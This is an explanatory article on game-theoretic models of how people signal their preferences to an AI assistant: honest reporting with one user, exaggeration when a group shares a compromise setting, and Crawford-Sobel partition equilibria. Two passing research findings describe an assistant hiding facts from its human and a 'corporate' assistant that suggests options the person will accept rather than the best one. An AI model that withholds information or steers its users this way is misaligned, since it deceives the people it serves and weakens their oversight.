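# Cheap talk and signaling when several people tell one assistant their preferences

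## One person and one assistant: why teaching is honest

In game theory, cheap talk consists of messages that are non-binding and cannot be verified, and sending them does not itself affect the sender's payoff. Signaling is the broader subject of how someone with private information conveys it to someone without it, through words or actions. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s with job applicants and expert advisers in mind. It also applies to an AI assistant, which has to learn what people want before it can help them, and has to learn this mostly from what they say and do.

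An assistant that serves one person can usually trust what that person tells it about their preferences, since misleading it would get them worse help. When an assistant serves several people who disagree and acts on a compromise between them, each person can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. We start with the one-person case because the problem with several people arises when one of that case's assumptions no longer holds.

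### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard model of the one-person case, which most researchers now call an assistance game. Its two players are a human and an assistant. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state once both have acted. It also specifies the preferences the human might have, written θ (theta), and a reward function that scores every combination of state and actions for each θ. The remaining parts are a probability distribution over starting states and preferences, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

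At the start of play, a starting state and a θ are drawn at random. The human sees θ and the assistant does not, although both know the distribution it came from. At each step both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The assistant therefore has no interests that conflict with the human's, even while it is unsure what the human likes.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) give a cooking example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes) but cannot name the dish. At each step, the human and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both score 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise. The assistant learns nothing about the dish if the human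 starts with meat, which both recipes need, but starting with a tomato shows that the human wants soup. Neither is programmed to teach or to watch for lessons, but the shared score gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to watch.

In game theory, a person's type is what they privately know about their own preference. In the simplest cases it is a single number between 0 and 1, such as their ideal thermostat setting, where 0 is the coldest and 1 is the warmest. The prior is what the assistant believes about the type before it hears anything, and a report is any message the person sends about their type. After a report, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the types that were more likely to send that report.

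An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Where one side has private information, game theorists also require beliefs to fit the strategies. For example, if only people who like warm rooms ever say "warm", the assistant must conclude that anyone who says it likes warm rooms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, described the assistance game in this form, with the human as sender and the assistant as receiver. Equilibrium is a fairly weak requirement, because both players might still do better by changing their strategies together.

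Social welfare is a formula that turns several people's payoffs into one number for the assistant to maximize. The utilitarian version adds the payoffs up, and the egalitarian version uses the lowest payoff. No such formula is necessary with one human. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that with several humans the game is no longer fully cooperative, because the assistant pursues social welfare while each human pursues their own payoff.

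### Why misreporting does not pay

In the thermostat example, the person's ideal setting θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant chooses a setting a, and both lose (a − θ)², the squared distance between the setting and the ideal. Without a report, the assistant's best choice is the middle, 0.5. Its expected loss is then the variance of θ, 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the person reports a number r and the assistant sets the thermostat to r. Someone whose ideal is 0.7 loses nothing by reporting 0.7 and loses 0.04 by reporting 0.9. In general, a person with ideal θ who reports r loses (r − θ)², which is zero only when r equals θ, so telling the truth is their single best reply to an assistant that believes them. Believing the report is also the assistant's best reply to a person who tells the truth, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. It is fully revealing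 because each type sends a different report and the assistant learns θ exactly. Neither player loses anything, so neither could prefer any other outcome.

The squared loss is convenient but not necessary. In any game where the players share one payoff, the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff is an equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one player would produce a pair with an even higher expected payoff, which is impossible. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use this argument to prove that the solutions of their own games are stable. If the human can also send a report that doesn't itself affect the payoff, with a distinct message for every possible θ, the best pair does as well as an assistant that knew θ from the start, and no pair can do better. Because the payoff is shared, a report that improves the assistant's choice raises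 both players' payoffs by the same amount.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a matching result for a richer kind of report, a list of the person's choices between pairs of options. The person's best message is again the honest list. The researchers note an exception when people choose with some random error. Someone who knows in advance that they will mistakenly turn down the better of two options may do best to send a report that leads the assistant to the same mistaken ranking. The researchers expect honesty to be best again when the person and the assistant interact repeatedly, but they leave the proof for later.

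A more serious limitation is that the proof of honesty does not cover cases where the person and the assistant have different payoffs. The same work considers an assistant that proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept, a policy it labels "corporate" because companies that charge by use profit from frequent interaction. Even if it knows exactly what a rational person wants, such an assistant may suggest any option that beats the status quo and never suggest the best one.

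Shared payoffs also keep information from doing harm. A single decision-maker can always ignore a fact, so learning one never lowers their expected payoff. In games with competing interests, public news can leave every player worse off. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, extend the single-person result to assistance games in which neither side sees the whole state of the world. They also found that if the human picks the action with the highest immediate payoff, a well-intentioned assistant may have to hide facts from them, because the choices they make without those facts reveal what they care about. If the human has a free channel for stating preferences, the assistant no longer has any reason to hide things.

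### Teaching by example

People often show what they want instead of saying it, and a good demonstration can differ from what they would do if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

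A human working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. For any other value, two of the better item are worth more. An assistant that expects this infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of both. Now suppose the human has θ = 0.49 and so likes staples slightly more.

| Human makes | Worth to the human | Assistant then makes | Worth to the human | Total |
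|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making one of each loses 0.02 and gains 4.10. In general, one of each yields a total of 51, two staples yield 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips yield 92θ. One of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). The assistant's replies are still its best ones after the human switches to this rule, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

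The human's move is honest, even though someone who prefers staples has acted like someone who does not care. An assistant that understands the rule correctly concludes that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. An assistant that still expects the human to act as they would alone concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but it is off by just 0.01 and still makes what the human wants. Researchers call such demonstrations pedagogic because the human picks an action partly for what the assistant will learn from it. The average benefit across all values of θ is modest, about 0.27 on a base of 69, because only people near the middle have anything to correct.

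Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation, with a computer in the human's role. A demonstrator steered through a grid with patches of high and low reward, and the assistant inferred the reward from the path. An expert acting for itself went straight to the best patch and stayed there, so the assistant learned little about the others. A demonstrator that was teaching visited both good patches. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the assistant's estimate was better after teaching on every measure the team used. In that setting, teaching helps someone who can work out how the assistant learns. The simulation could not test whether ordinary people teach this way.

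The assistant also has to read the human's action as one chosen in order to be understood. In the block-building game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, two blocks already stand in a stack and each player adds one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants both at the side and puts a block there, but the assistant initially gave that shape a probability of only 0.2. An assistant that assumes the human is ignoring it reasons that everyone who wants both blocks at the side would make this move, as would half of those who want the mixed shape. Its probability for the side shape rises to one third, which is still below one half, so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. No legal move by the human would have prevented this. A better assistant also considers that someone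 who wanted the mixed shape would have done slightly better to start on top, where a block fits only that shape and leaves the assistant the least room for error. It therefore concludes with certainty that a human who starts at the side wants both blocks there. Neither kind of human loses anything by signaling this way, because both moves are useful building work.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

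People can thus report to an assistant through words or actions, and the theory treats the two differently. A report is cheap talk if it meets three conditions: sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff, it does not bind the sender or the receiver to any later action, and nobody can verify it. Saying "0.7" to the thermostat meets all three. So does a message sent through the channel that Emmons and colleagues add to their games, because it reaches the assistant and has no other effect on the world. Cheap talk can greatly affect what people end up with, but only through what the listener does after hearing it. The term does not imply that the talk is false or worthless, since the thermostat report is cheap talk and fully reveals the person's preference.

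A costly signal is an act that conveys a preference and itself changes the payoff of the person who performs it. Choosing the mixed pair of office supplies is one, since it lowers the payoff of someone with θ = 0.49 by 0.02. The loss serves no purpose in that game, because the human would gladly have said "0.49" without losing anything, and the assistant would have had no reason to doubt it.

When interests diverge, the effort a message takes can make it credible. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who recommends a student to an employer. Only the professor knows whether the student is strong or typical. A strong letter takes 4 units of effort and a weak one takes none, so the employer can learn something from a strong letter because not every student is worth the effort to the professor. An AI writing tool then cuts the effort to 1 unit. In the new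 equilibrium, the employer takes the letter into account only one time in six, employers hire fewer students, and the professor is worse off than before. The professor cannot credibly promise to write without the tool, and so loses a way to make a recommendation believable.

### When nobody listens

Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the one-person game, but there are others. Suppose the person reports a random number, without regard to θ, and the assistant ignores it and sets the thermostat to 0.5. Neither can gain by changing alone, since the number carries no information about θ and the assistant would ignore any other number too. This is therefore also an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. It exists in every cheap-talk game, and in some games where interests conflict it is the only equilibrium.

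With a shared payoff, the person and the assistant both prefer honest reporting to babbling, because babbling gives each of them an average loss of 1/12 and honest reporting gives them none. But they have to switch together. If only the person changes and starts telling the truth, the assistant still chooses 0.5 and the loss stays at 1/12. If only the assistant changes and starts following the reports, it follows random numbers and the loss doubles to 1/6.

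A common language mostly solves this, since a person who says "warmer" and an assistant that understands English already have a code. They would do equally well if both used "warmer" to mean "colder". Where no language exists, the two have to build a code out of actions that also earn reward. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They give learning rules for both players that, over many rounds, secure on average at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. This limit would hold even for a central planner who chose both players' strategies, so it does not come from distrust between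 them.

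## How a second person gives everyone a reason to exaggerate

When only one person uses a thermostat, they do best by reporting their preference honestly, because the assistant aims for whatever setting they want. Benavoli and colleagues identify this shared goal as the key difference between an assistance game and signaling games in general, where the receiver may have aims of its own. Now suppose a second person moves in, and the assistant sets the thermostat to a compromise between the two people's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned an assistant for a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension of their model, but did not work it out.

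### One setting for everyone

Economists had already studied much the same problem in public services. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, considered a decision-maker who hears from a group and then picks one level of something they all share, such as the pace of a lecture or the size of a local health service. The same model fits an assistant. Each of n people has an ideal setting θ between 0 and 1 that only they know. If the assistant chooses y, a person with ideal θ loses (y − θ)². Everyone reports at the same time, reports are cheap talk, and no money changes hands. The assistant reads the reports and then chooses y, without having committed to a rule, and aims to minimize the total loss.

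If the assistant knew everyone's ideal, it would choose their mean, m. The summed loss equals n(y − m)² plus the sum of the squared distances between the ideals and m. The assistant can influence only the first term, which is zero when y = m. If it is unsure of the ideals, it estimates each one from that person's report and chooses the mean of the estimates. Its remaining uncertainty raises the expected loss but does not change the best choice.

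Each person therefore has a weight of 1/n. A report that raises the assistant's estimate of someone's ideal by 0.1 raises the setting by 0.05 in a household of two and by 0.01 in a group of ten. Each person still wants y to equal their own θ, so they have a reason to exaggerate to compensate for their small weight.

### An assistant that believes everyone

A naive assistant takes reports at face value and averages them. Suppose two flatmates want settings of 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each knows what the other wants. If both are honest, the setting is 0.55. The first flatmate can do better by claiming 0.1, because the average of 0.1 and 0.7 is 0.4. In general, a flatmate's best report is twice their own ideal minus the other's report, or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. If the first reports 0.1, this formula gives the second 1.3, so the second reports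 1. The formula then gives the first −0.2, so the first reports 0.

| Reports | Setting | Loss of the first (wants 0.4) | Loss of the second (wants 0.7) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.050 |

When the reports reach 0 and 1, neither flatmate can gain by changing theirs, so the process stops. The summed loss is 0.050, compared with 0.045 if both had told the truth. The first flatmate is better off than under honest reporting, and the second is worse off.

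Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, analyzed this game for any number of people. One of the real institutions they had in mind was in Ontario, where households could direct their property taxes to the public or the separate school board, so the public schools' share was an average of individual choices, weighted by tax paid. They proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium outcome. Everyone whose ideal is above the outcome reports the highest number allowed, since otherwise they could raise their report and pull the outcome toward their ideal, and everyone whose ideal is below it reports 0. Only someone whose ideal equals the outcome may report anything in between.

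For two flatmates with equal weight, the outcome is the median of their two ideals and 0.5. This can be worse than in the first example. If they want 0.6 and 0.8, the second reports 1, the first reports 0.2, and the setting is 0.6. The more moderate flatmate gets exactly what they want, and the summed loss is 0.04, twice what it would be if both were honest. If they want 0.3 and 0.7, the exaggerations cancel and the setting is 0.5, as it would be if both were honest. Flatmates who want 0 and 1 tell the truth, because neither has a more extreme number to report.

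In a large group, exaggeration can move the outcome only a limited distance. Renault and Trannoy (2011) found that if the average ideal is 0.5, the outcome stays within roughly 0.2 of it. Suppose everyone has the same small weight and the outcome is y. Only people with ideals of at least y report anything above 0, and since nobody can report more than 1, these people must make up at least a fraction y of the group. The true average is therefore at least y × y. If it is 0.5, y can be at most the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The outcome reaches this limit if 71 percent of the group want 0.71 and the rest want 0. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives a lower limit of about 0.29.

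People who share an assistant often do not know each other's ideals, so they must respond to the reports they expect. Suppose that ideals are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that everyone uses the same reporting strategy, which treats high and low ideals symmetrically. Each person then expects the others' reports to average 0.5. In a group of n people, the best response is to report a position n times as far from 0.5 as one's ideal, or the nearest end of the scale if that position falls outside it. With two people, someone who wants 0.6 reports 0.7, anyone who wants less than 0.25 reports 0, and anyone who wants more than 0.75 reports 1. On average, half of the people in groups of two report 0 or 1, as do 90 percent of those in groups of ten.

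Exaggerating here means reporting an ideal that is further than one's true ideal from the expected average of the others. Because people above that average overstate and people below it understate, the assistant cannot correct the reports by subtracting a fixed amount from each.

### An assistant that expects exaggeration

A more sophisticated assistant would not take a report of 1 literally. *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews* uses online ratings to show what happens next. A reviewer who mildly likes a product gives it five stars, because one review among many has little influence. Readers learn to discount five-star reviews, which gives reviewers even more reason to exaggerate. Ratings do cluster at one and five stars, as this account predicts, although people with strong opinions may also be more likely to write reviews.

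A simple discount fails in the thermostat example. Suppose the assistant divides every report's distance from 0.5 by k before it averages. To get the setting they want, a person now has to multiply their true distance from 0.5 by k to undo the discount, and by n, the number of people, to make up for the averaging. They therefore exaggerate by a factor of kn where the scale leaves room. The discount cancels the exaggeration only if k = kn, which requires n = 1. If the assistant raises k to match the exaggeration it sees, people exaggerate by n times the new k.

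This rules out one way of reading the reports. To rule out every method that would recover people's exact ideals, we need to know what setting a person can expect if the assistant correctly interprets all reports. Keep the assumption that the ideals are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the assistant believes that a person's ideal is θ, the expected setting from that person's point of view is

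θ/n + (n − 1)/(2n).

The first term is the person's own contribution to the mean. The second comes from the other n − 1 people. The assistant's estimate for each of them averages 1/2 however much they reveal, because correct Bayesian estimates are neither too high nor too low on average.

With two or more people, the expected setting is therefore closer to 1/2 than θ is, unless θ is exactly 1/2. The gap between what the person wants and what they can expect is (n − 1)/n times the distance between θ and 1/2. It is zero for one person, half that distance for two people, and almost the whole distance for a large group.

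### Why the assistant cannot learn everyone's exact ideal

Kawamura's central negative result is that no fully revealing equilibrium, in which each type sends a separate message, exists when n is 2 or more. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such an equilibrium exists, and consider a person whose θ is between 1/2 and 1.

1. If this person sends the message that belongs to their own type, the expected setting is below θ, by the gap given above.
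2. If they send the message that belongs to a slightly higher type θ′, the assistant believes θ′, and the expected setting rises by (θ′ − θ)/n. If θ′ is close enough to θ, this closes part of the gap without overshooting.
3. The person's expected loss is the squared gap plus the variance of the setting, which comes entirely from the other people's reports. The switch reduces the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

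The person therefore gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the strategies were an equilibrium. The same argument applies in reverse to someone below 1/2. The proof doesn't depend on how the messages are worded, so a richer language or a longer questionnaire would not help. Only three types cannot gain by imitating another. A person at 1/2 already expects the right setting, and people at 0 and 1 have no more extreme type to imitate. Less exact honesty is still possible in equilibrium, such as truthfully saying which half of the scale one's ideal is in.

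How much someone gains by exaggerating depends on the size of the group. Take a person with an ideal of 0.7 and an assistant that believes all reports, and suppose everyone else is honest:

| People | Expected setting if honest | Best claim | Expected setting after that claim | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.567 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.0167 |
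| 10 | 0.520 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.0012 |

Kawamura describes the incentive to exaggerate as growing with the number of people. The claims people want to make do become more exaggerated, but the benefit of a false claim eventually shrinks, because one report in a hundred hardly changes the setting. The model includes no penalty for lying, and in a large group even a mild dislike of lying could outweigh so small a benefit.

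A rational assistant is not fooled on average, so the flatmates do not gain from being free to exaggerate. If both could be bound to honesty before learning their own ideals, each would expect to lose 1/24. If the assistant learned nothing and always chose 0.5, each would expect to lose 1/12. Both would therefore prefer honesty at that stage, but once they learn their ideals, a flatmate with almost any ideal has a reason to exaggerate.

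The result holds even if the assistant does not know how tastes are distributed. Kawamura also considers a large population whose range of ideals is unknown, so people treat their own taste as evidence about everyone else's. A person with ideal θ then expects the others to average 1/4 + θ/2, which is halfway between θ and the middle. Someone who wants 0.7 expects the others to want 0.6 on average, so in a group of two, their best claim to an assistant that believes them is 0.8 instead of 0.9. More generally, people multiply their distance from the middle by (n + 1)/2 instead of n. They exaggerate less, but the factor is still greater than 1 for any group of two or more, so full revelation fails again. The factor would fall to 1 only if each person expected the others' average ideal to equal their own.

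### Why a coordinator can no longer prescribe honesty

A convenient way to find the best behavior in the one-person game is to imagine a coordinator who knows only what both players know, and so does not know θ. Before play begins, the coordinator gives the human a policy for what to report for each possible θ, and gives the assistant a policy for responding. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) used this device to turn a problem with several decision-makers into one with a single decision-maker who cannot see everything, which standard methods can analyze. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied it to the assistance game and showed that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the assistant's belief about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most problems of its kind.

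The method relies on a shared payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states this condition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, where the coordinator maximizes a reward that belongs to the whole team. The method would still work with two flatmates if each cared about the sum of their losses. The coordinator would tell both to be honest and tell the assistant to take the mean. The flatmate who wants 0.4 would have no reason to claim 0.1, since this would raise the sum from 0.045 to 0.090. The method fails when each flatmate cares only about their own loss, because the same claim reduces that flatmate's loss from 0.0225 to zero. The assistant cannot detect the false report because it never sees θ, so it keeps interpreting the report as if the flatmate were following the coordinator's instruction to be honest.

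Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, replaced the coordinator with one virtual player per participant for cases where payoffs differ. Each virtual player sees only the common information and chooses a policy for its participant to maximize that participant's payoff. The researchers proved that the equilibria of this game correspond exactly to those of the original. But finding them is no longer a single maximization, because each policy must be a best reply to the others.

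Suppose the two flatmates' ideals can each be any of eleven equally likely values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. To test whether honesty is an equilibrium, we compare the truth with ten false reports for each of the eleven types, which makes 110 comparisons per person. A coordinator with a shared payoff could skip these comparisons. In this example, honesty fails for eight of the eleven types. Someone who wants 0.6, for instance, expects a setting of 0.55 after an honest report and 0.6 after claiming 0.7.

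Nayyar and colleagues also give a procedure that computes equilibria by working backward from the last step. It works only if what the players can infer from common information does not depend on the strategies they have been using. Reports about preferences violate this condition. A report of 0.9 means a true preference of 0.9 if people are honest, but 0.7 if they double their distance from the middle. The assistant's interpretation and the people's reporting strategies therefore have to be found together.

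Exaggeration can persist even if the assistant acts as a mediator, hearing each person in private and then privately recommending what each should do. Game theorists call the stable outcomes of this arrangement communication equilibria. Garrido-Merchán points out that these equilibria require people to be willing to report truthfully and follow the recommendations, and that building a communication channel does not by itself create that willingness. In the thermostat case, privacy changes nothing, because the flatmates have the same incentive to exaggerate whether or not they hear each other's reports.

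### When the problem disappears

People have a reason to exaggerate because they share one setting. If each flatmate has a thermostat in their own room, the assistant can give each of them exactly what they ask for, and the problem splits into two one-person games. *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* (Kawamura, 2007) compares the two cases. When the decision-maker can choose a separate action for each person and wants each to get what they want, everyone can be fully honest. When it has to choose one action for all n people, its response to each report weakens to 1/n and people exaggerate.

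Separate settings help only if the assistant knows who sent which report. Kawamura proves that if reports are anonymous and everyone uses the same reporting strategy, the decision-maker will choose the same action for everybody. It can't match reports to people, so it ends up with the same belief about each of them. Even in a house with a thermostat in every room, the assistant would then set every room to the same temperature, and people would again have an incentive to exaggerate.

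A similar conflict arises when a company trains a single AI model on many people's judgments. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models labelers whose data determine one policy, which is meant to maximize average welfare. A labeler can misreport by labeling as someone with different preferences would. As with the thermostat, all the labelers get the same result, and each may prefer a different policy to the compromise that honest labels would produce.

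## Crawford and Sobel's model: one speaker with a known bias

An assistant that compromises between several people cannot learn everyone's exact ideal, but it may still learn roughly what each person wants. Economists study how much information gets through in a simpler game with one speaker and one listener. According to Wolitzky's (2024) MIT slides on cheap talk, *Lecture 4*, Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that costless messages have different effects when interests coincide and when they conflict. Interest in the cases in between led to Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that a speaker who wants somewhat more than the listener does can credibly say roughly, but not exactly, where the truth lies. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise the speaker can be.

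### Who knows what

The speaker is the person who reports, and the listener is the assistant. In the simplest version, the game runs as follows:

1. The speaker learns θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The speaker sends a message, in any words they like.
3. The listener reads the message, without seeing θ, and chooses an outcome y.

The listener loses (y − θ)² and so wants y to equal θ. The speaker loses (y − θ − b)² and so wants y to equal θ + b, where the bias b is a fixed positive number. Both know b, the distribution of θ, and the two loss formulas. Neither can commit in advance to a way of reporting or responding.

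The lecturer in a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare course on game theory compares the bias b to the known leaning of a policy adviser. Two central bankers may agree that a weaker economy calls for lower interest rates, but one always wants rates slightly lower than the other.

A bias of this kind can arise in a shared home when one flatmate cares only about warmth and the other, who pays for the heating, cares only about the bill. The assistant knows what heat costs, so only the first flatmate has anything to report. If the heating is set to y and this flatmate's ideal setting is t, they lose (y − t)² and the flatmate who pays loses 0.1y. The sum of the two losses is lowest at y = t − 0.05, so the assistant would always choose that setting, which we can call θ. The first flatmate wants θ + 0.05, so b = 0.05. Since the assistant knows b, it could work out the flatmate's ideal from θ.

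### Why the assistant cannot just subtract the bias

If the assistant believed every report, a flatmate with θ = 0.4 could claim 0.45 and get exactly the setting they want. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) work out the general case, in which an honest speaker loses b² and a speaker who overstates θ by b loses nothing. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium for any positive b.

Subtracting 0.05 from every report fails because, whatever fixed amount the assistant subtracts, the flatmate gains by adding 0.05 more than that. Discounting exaggerated reports in a group fails for the same reason.

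This argument requires θ to vary continuously. Wolitzky gives an example in which θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, someone at 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the outcome then misses their ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. But with a bias below 1/8, the same claim would overshoot by more than the honest report falls short, so everyone would tell the truth. This works only if people's actual preferences come in steps. Giving people a dial with four positions does not have the same effect if their ideals can lie anywhere between them.

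### Saying only "low" or "high"

Suppose instead that the flatmate says only whether θ is below or above 0.5. The assistant responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.25 for "low" and 0.75 for "high". A flatmate with θ = 0.48 wants 0.53, which is closer to 0.75, and so says "high". Any flatmate with θ above 0.45 would do the same.

If the assistant takes this into account, its settings fall to 0.225 and 0.725. The flatmate now says "high" whenever θ is above 0.425, and after another round of adjustment the cut is at 0.4125. With further rounds, the cut approaches 0.4, where the assistant's settings are 0.2 and 0.7. A flatmate with θ = 0.4 wants 0.45, exactly halfway between them, and does not care which word they use. Anyone with a lower θ does better saying "low", and anyone with a higher θ does better saying "high". Neither side can gain by changing its behavior, so this is an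 equilibrium.

For any bias, we can find the cut c directly. The assistant chooses c/2 after "low" and (c + 1)/2 after "high". The person at the cut wants c + b, and is indifferent if this is halfway between the two settings:

c + b = (2c + 1)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

The "high" interval has to be longer than the "low" one because the flatmate is tempted to say "high". Its midpoint is then so far up the scale that a flatmate near the cut who said "high" would get much more heat than they want. A report of "low" goes against the flatmate's known bias, so it can be more precise and still be credible.

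If b reaches 1/4, the cut falls to zero and no "low" interval remains. The flatmate would then always say "high", and the assistant would learn nothing.

We also need to specify how the assistant responds if the flatmate uses an unexpected word, such as "scorching". The assistant can treat it as "low", and then nobody has a reason to use it. This solution depends on talk being free. The lecturer in the MIT OpenCourseWare course contrasts it with an employer who expects applicants to go to college but would treat those who did not as if they had. Applicants would skip college and get the same wage without the cost.

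### Adding more intervals

The same reasoning works for reports such as "low, medium or high". Divide the scale into N intervals, with cuts at c₁, c₂ and so on, and set c₀ = 0 and c_N = 1. The assistant responds to each report with the midpoint of the interval it names. A person whose θ is exactly at a cut must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side:

cᵢ + b = (cᵢ₋₁ + 2cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁)/4.

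This is called the indifference condition. Rearranging it gives

cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one before it. If two neighboring intervals had equal lengths, the average of their midpoints would be the cut between them. The person at the cut is indifferent only if that average is b above the cut, so the upper midpoint has to rise by 2b. With the cut fixed, this requires the top end of the upper interval to rise by 4b.

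If the person at each cut is indifferent between the intervals on either side, honesty is optimal for every type, as *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) explains for a model with the same structure. Someone just above a cut wants a slightly higher outcome than the person at the cut, so they prefer the higher of the two intervals' midpoints. Reporting an interval further away would only move the outcome further from their ideal.

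The intervals also have to fill the scale exactly. If the first one has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use this model as a benchmark for language models and give the resulting length of the first interval:

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

This is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Two intervals therefore require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, four below 1/24, and ten below 1/180. If one number of intervals is possible, every smaller number is too, down to one, which is the babbling equilibrium.

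With the heating bill, b is 1/20, which allows three intervals:

| Flatmate's θ | Length of interval | Assistant's setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A flatmate at the lower cut wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3. One at the upper cut wants 0.517, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.733. A fourth interval is impossible because the first interval would then need a length of −0.05. Dickhaut and colleagues' software finds the same partition for this bias, along with the two-interval equilibrium with its cut at 0.4 and the equilibrium with no cut.

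### How much the assistant learns

After a report, the assistant knows which interval contains θ but not where in the interval it is. If the interval has length ℓ, the remaining variance is ℓ²/12. Since θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ, the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the average. The lengths average 1/N and increase in steps of 4b, so adding up all N terms gives the residual variance:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

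N equal intervals would leave a variance of 1/(12N²). The rest of the loss comes from making the intervals unequal to keep the speaker honest.

For b = 1/20 and three intervals, the residual variance is about 0.0159, compared with 1/12, or about 0.0833, before the report. The flatmate's report therefore removes about 81 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent if there were only two intervals. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) includes a case we can use to check the formula. With a bias of 1/10, the best equilibrium has one cut at 0.3 and a residual variance of 37/1200, so the speaker's report removes 63 percent of the variance.

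The next table shows the equilibrium with the most intervals for several values of b. Hasani Balyani and colleagues list the cuts for four of these biases (0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12), and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Cuts | Share of variance revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 84% |
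| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The share that stays hidden is close to 4b for any bias up to 1/4. It equals 4b at the thresholds where another interval becomes possible, and is slightly lower between them. As the bias falls, the number of intervals jumps at each threshold, but the information conveyed rises continuously because each new interval starts with a length of zero. For example, a flatmate with a bias of 0.08 can send three reports, but uses the lowest only about 1 percent of the time.

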